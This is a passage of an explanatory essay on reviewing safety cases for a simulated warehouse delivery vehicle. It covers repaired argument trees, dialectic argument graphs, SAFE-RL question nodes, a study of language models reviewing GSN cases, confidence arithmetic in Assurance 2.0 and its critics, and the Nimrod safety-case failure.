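G1 (goal): In missions of up to 250 steps, at up to 1 m/s on dry, level
           concrete, with loads of up to 10 kg and the gate closed, the
           real collision probability of controller release 3 is at most
           2 percentage points above its probability in simulator
           version 1.4.
  S1 (strategy): Argument over components, timing and software, and over
                 their combined effect
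    G3: With loads of up to 10 kg, real stopping distance is at most 10%
        longer than simulated.
      Sn1: Log of 60 test drives with an empty vehicle
      Sn2: Log of 60 test drives with a 10 kg load
    G11: While the gate is closed, the vehicle's area contains nothing
         else that it could hit.
    G12: Real commands take effect at most 30 ms later than simulated.
    G15: With every permitted error present at once, the simulated
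         collision probability rises by at most 2 percentage points.
    (The other claims are unchanged.)
```

The tree's claims are now better supported but narrower. The controller's safety case cites G1 through an away goal, so its authors must now address heavier loads some other way. They also need an argument that the vehicle stops safely when somebody opens the gate, because there are still people in the warehouse, though the simulator's claim no longer covers them.

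### Reviewing as a dialogue

The repaired tree doesn't show that G11 was once false. The team could keep the crossed-out boxes, but after a year of reviews the diagram would be unreadable. Wilsdorf and colleagues complain more broadly that argument trees show only finished products and handle links between branches badly.

*Dialectic Models for Documenting and Conducting Simulation Studies* (Zschaler, Wilsdorf and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the conversation between a *proponent* and an *opponent* and letting software build the argument from it. The proponent puts forward research questions, requirements, models and experiments, and the opponent challenges them. One person can play both parts. Only four of the 16 kinds of move belong to the opponent: attacking a requirement, attacking a model, attacking an experiment, and running an experiment to show that a model fails a requirement.

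Adapted to the delivery vehicle, an exchange might go like this:

| Move | What happens | Does the claim that the simulator meets the requirement stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent proposes a requirement | Real stopping distances must be at most 10% longer than simulated ones. | Nobody has made the claim yet. |
| Proponent proposes a model | Version 1.4 meets the requirement. | Yes |
| Opponent counters the model | With a 15 kg load, real stopping distances are 18% longer. | No |
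| Proponent replaces the model | Version 1.5 includes the effect of load. | Yes, for version 1.5, until someone counters it |

Each move adds elements to an *argument graph* and never deletes any, so the graph preserves the history of the argument. The graph can also link elements that a tree would keep on separate branches. When the proponent proposes a requirement, the software adds a general rule about what a model that meets the requirement would establish. When the proponent later proposes a model, the software uses that rule to connect the model to the research question.

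A program called a solver then works out which arguments still stand. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. The solver understands only attacks, so the software has to translate support into attacks first. If $A$ supports $B$, it inserts an artificial argument $\varepsilon$:

$$A\xrightarrow{\text{attacks}}\varepsilon\xrightarrow{\text{attacks}}B$$

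While $A$ stands, it defeats $\varepsilon$, so $B$ also stands. If someone defeats $A$, nothing stops $\varepsilon$ from defeating $B$. A fault found in one piece of evidence therefore affects every conclusion that relies on it, and nobody has to trace the links by hand.

Zschaler and colleagues tested the method on the early part of the LRP6 receptor study that Wilsdorf and colleagues had used. The first model in that study failed to reproduce the laboratory data. The solver rejected the claim that the study had found a mechanism to explain the data when the researchers entered this failure as a move, but accepted the claim when they left the move out.

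That second result should worry anyone who wants to use the method for safety. The modellers had not yet run any experiments, and the claim stood only because nobody had attacked it. Accepting unchallenged claims is a sensible default in a conversation between scientists, but in a safety case a claim without evidence should count as unsupported. The translation also seems too strict when two independent tests each support a claim. Each test has its own $\varepsilon$, so the claim is defeated if either test is, even if the other would have been enough. Zschaler and colleagues say that other ways of translating support are possible and plan to explore them.

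In principle, the method answers the complaint about static trees. Someone who finds a flaw in a cited experiment a year after publication can add one move and see which conclusions still hold. So far, though, Zschaler and colleagues have only a prototype and one partial example, with moves suited to studies of what causes an effect. The solver also doesn't weigh attacks by strength, so an 18% error and a spelling mistake in the test report would each defeat a claim if someone entered them as attacks.

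### Questions in place of claims

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework that builds the challenge into the diagram from the start. It uses GSN's hierarchy for reinforcement learning systems but puts *question nodes* between the subgoals and the evidence, because affirming claims in a diagram may reinforce bias. SAFE-RL has three main goals (readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control) and 17 questions, each of which needs evidence or a written justification.

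One question is whether the system can detect situations outside its training. Three people answered for their own projects, two of them members of the research team. The first described measuring how far new observations lie from the training data, and the third said that an algorithm detects an adversary. The second wrote, "I don't have a complete answer for this", then assumed that the drone already had some anomaly detection. That answer is more honest than many entries in safety cases, and a reviewer who read it would know exactly where to look. However, the published table has a tick beside all three answers.

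The questions quoted in the paper can be answered with yes or no, and a system's author knows that the expected answer is yes. An open question such as "How late can a real command take effect when the vehicle's computer is busy?" might do better than "Are delays acceptable?" because it calls for a measurement rather than reassurance. None of SAFE-RL's ten subgoals specifically covers simulator accuracy, so the delivery vehicle's team would have to write those questions itself. Dearstyne and colleagues show that people can use the framework, but they do not compare it with an ordinary safety case to see whether it reduces bias.

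### Language models as reviewers

A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so reviewers have good reason to want help. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used four language models to review four published GSN cases, including ones for Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that delivers painkillers, and a messaging server. The models received each case as structured text and reviewed it for comprehension, form, clarity and weaknesses in the reasoning. The team tried three kinds of prompt and ran each review five times, producing 960 reviews in total.

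One researcher then scored all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were. The averages were:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with an example review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Clear instructions helped every model a great deal. The average scores overstate how useful the reviews were, because the models scored much higher for being informative than for being useful. Even with the best prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 for usefulness when it checked the form and about 3 for everything else.

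The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different claims, only one of which had support below it. Gemini wrongly reported that both lacked support. The models usually found at least half of the duplicated labels but often missed some, and they sometimes overlooked claims marked as undeveloped. A few lines of code would always find all the duplicated labels and marked claims, so language models are the wrong tool for that part of a review. The models also raised objections about documents that the cases cited but that nobody had given them.

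The models also rated the quality of the cases. Their average ratings were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but they hardly agreed on individual cases. A standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. If a team asked one model for a verdict on its safety case, the verdict would depend mainly on which model it chose.

All four models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, so these scores almost certainly understate what current models can do. Testing newer models would not fix the study's other weakness, which is that Yu and colleagues had no list of the true faults in each case. They could measure how helpful a review seemed but not what share of the faults it found. Planting known errors would solve this. The vehicle's team could make ten copies of its argument, hide one serious flaw in each, and count how many flaws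 a model finds before relying on it to review the real argument. The team could test human reviewers the same way.

Simulator arguments suit automated review better than most safety arguments because much of their evidence is data. A model with access to the logs, not just their titles, could recalculate the stopping distances, check that every comparison used version 1.4, and look for test drives that were left out. Someone who knows the warehouse would still have to decide whether the gate log matters.

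### Putting a number on confidence

A review leaves a list of doubts, some resolved and some not, and the person who approves the vehicle has to turn it into a decision. It is tempting to calculate one number. The original tree for the vehicle's collision claim has ten claims at the bottom. Suppose that the team is 95% confident in each of them, that the argument needs all ten, and that they are independent. The probability that all ten are true is then

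$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

To reach 95% for the whole set, the team would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. Barrett and colleagues met the same problem with a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, but each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

The best argument for doing such calculations is that reviewers who find each claim convincing on its own can easily feel just as sure of the conclusion, and the arithmetic shows that they should not. The calculations can also show where more work would help most. Raising one of the ten claims from 95% to 99% increases confidence in the conclusion only from 60% to 62%. If one claim were at 70% and the others at 95%, confidence in the conclusion would be 44%, and strengthening the weak claim would help far more than improving the rest.

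The result depends heavily on whether the claims fail independently. If all ten fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same bad set of camera recordings, the probability that all ten are true is 95%. If their failures never overlap, it is 50%, because the ten doubts of 5% add up. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues used, offers both multiplying the probabilities and this more cautious "sum of doubts".

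The 60% is the probability that every bottom claim is true. It does not include doubt about the argument step. If the team is only 80% sure that the ten claims together are enough, the figure falls to 48%. But the vehicle may well meet its collision tolerance even if one of the ten claims is false. For example, a stopping distance 11% longer than simulated would make the claim about stopping false, but might cause no extra collisions. The calculation therefore gives a lower limit for the probability of the conclusion, not an estimate.

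A separate line of argument can raise that limit quickly. Suppose the first line gives 60% confidence in the top claim, and paired real and simulated missions give 95%. If the two lines were independent, the probability that both fail would be $0.4\times 0.05=0.02$. Barrett and colleagues expect that diverse arguments for one claim might help in this way. Real arguments are rarely so independent, and both of these would be weaker if the tested vehicle were unlike the rest of the fleet.

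### The case against the numbers

Barrett and colleagues summarise a study by Graydon and Holloway, the most cited critics of methods for calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway found that people who propose these methods usually illustrate them with examples rather than testing them in experiments or against historical cases. Some of the methods gave implausible results. They concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to put a critical system into service.

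The vehicle's ten claims show one source of the trouble. Few engineers could say whether they are 90% or 95% sure that the software computes what its specification describes, but the difference greatly affects the total. If confidence in each claim is 95%, the total is 60%, and it falls to 35% if confidence in each is 90%.

Practitioners share these doubts. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 people interviewed had negative views of numerical methods, five were neutral or unclear, and one was positive. The positive interviewee had used Bayesian networks, which calculate how probabilities depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates.

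Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, do not think the criticism applies to their method. They use conservative formulas and calculate probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument logically valid and its evidence strong enough, so a high probability cannot make up for a bad argument. They say the absolute values mean little and that people should use them only to compare versions of an argument or to decide where to work next.

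This reply gives up most of what a decision-maker would want from the number, but it is reasonable because errors that make an absolute figure wrong can still leave comparisons correct. An engineer who overrates every claim by the same amount will usually still identify the weakest one. Whether Assurance 2.0's numbers lead to better decisions is unknown, and finding out would take the kind of test that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

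The rest of the method depends less on numbers. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) bases confidence on how many defeaters the team has considered and resolved, and how severe they were. Reviewers also ask how much each piece of evidence changed the team's confidence. If the team was already 90% sure that simulated stopping distances were accurate, even a long log that raises this to 95% adds little. Had the team started at 50%, the same increase to 95% would make the log the main reason for their confidence.

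The same reasoning shows which test to run next. Let $C$ be the claim, $E_1$ the evidence the team has and $E_2$ the evidence it might add. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(C\mid E_1)}=\frac{P(E_2\mid C,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1)}$$

New evidence raises confidence most when it would be likely if the claim were true but unlikely if it were false. Suppose the first test drives leave the team 60% confident in a claim, and a true claim would pass a second set of drives 90% of the time. If the team repeats the same drives on the same afternoon, a false claim might pass 85% of the time, because the same conditions hide the same error. Another pass would then raise confidence only to 61%. If the team instead uses a different vehicle with a full load on a worn floor, a false claim might pass only 15% of the time, and a pass would raise confidence to 90%.

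A simpler measure of confidence is the number of known defeaters that the team has resolved. Goodenough and colleagues proposed writing "2|3" when a team has resolved two of the three defeaters it knows about. The count is easy to understand and hard to fake outright, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. It can also make a more thorough team look worse. A team that resolves 9 of 10 defeaters scores better than one that searches harder and resolves 18 of 25, even though the second team has probably learned more about its simulator.

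### Confirmation bias

Everything so far assumes that reviewers want to find faults. People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favours safety cases but reports the criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

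The usual example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case in the preceding years, and it should have identified the fire risk. The official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the work had missed the danger, partly because people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after about 30 years of successful flying. The people involved treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

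A team that has trained controllers in the same simulator for years without a serious accident will likewise be inclined to treat the simulator's safety argument as a formality.

The Nimrod case is good evidence that a safety case can fail in this way, but it cannot show how often that happens or whether another method would have done better. Haddon-Cave also found incompetence and complacency, which would damage any kind of safety assessment. An engineer filling in a checklist for the Nimrod could have believed just as firmly that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have them written closer to the people who use the equipment, and rename them "risk cases" to keep attention on the danger.

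Defeaters are the other common reply. Assurance 2.0 requires a negative case alongside the positive one, and a record of any remaining doubts. This gives people permission to object, which matters in an organisation where everyone wants to ship the product. It does not guarantee serious objections, because authors can choose defeaters they know how to answer, and a diagram with many answered challenges looks more convincing than one with none.

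Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend bringing in outside "red-teamers" whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the safety case. For the delivery vehicle, one engineer from another department could do this in two weeks with full access to the logs. Their only task would be to write the best possible argument that simulator version 1.4 is not good enough to test release 3, and they would probably start with the gate.
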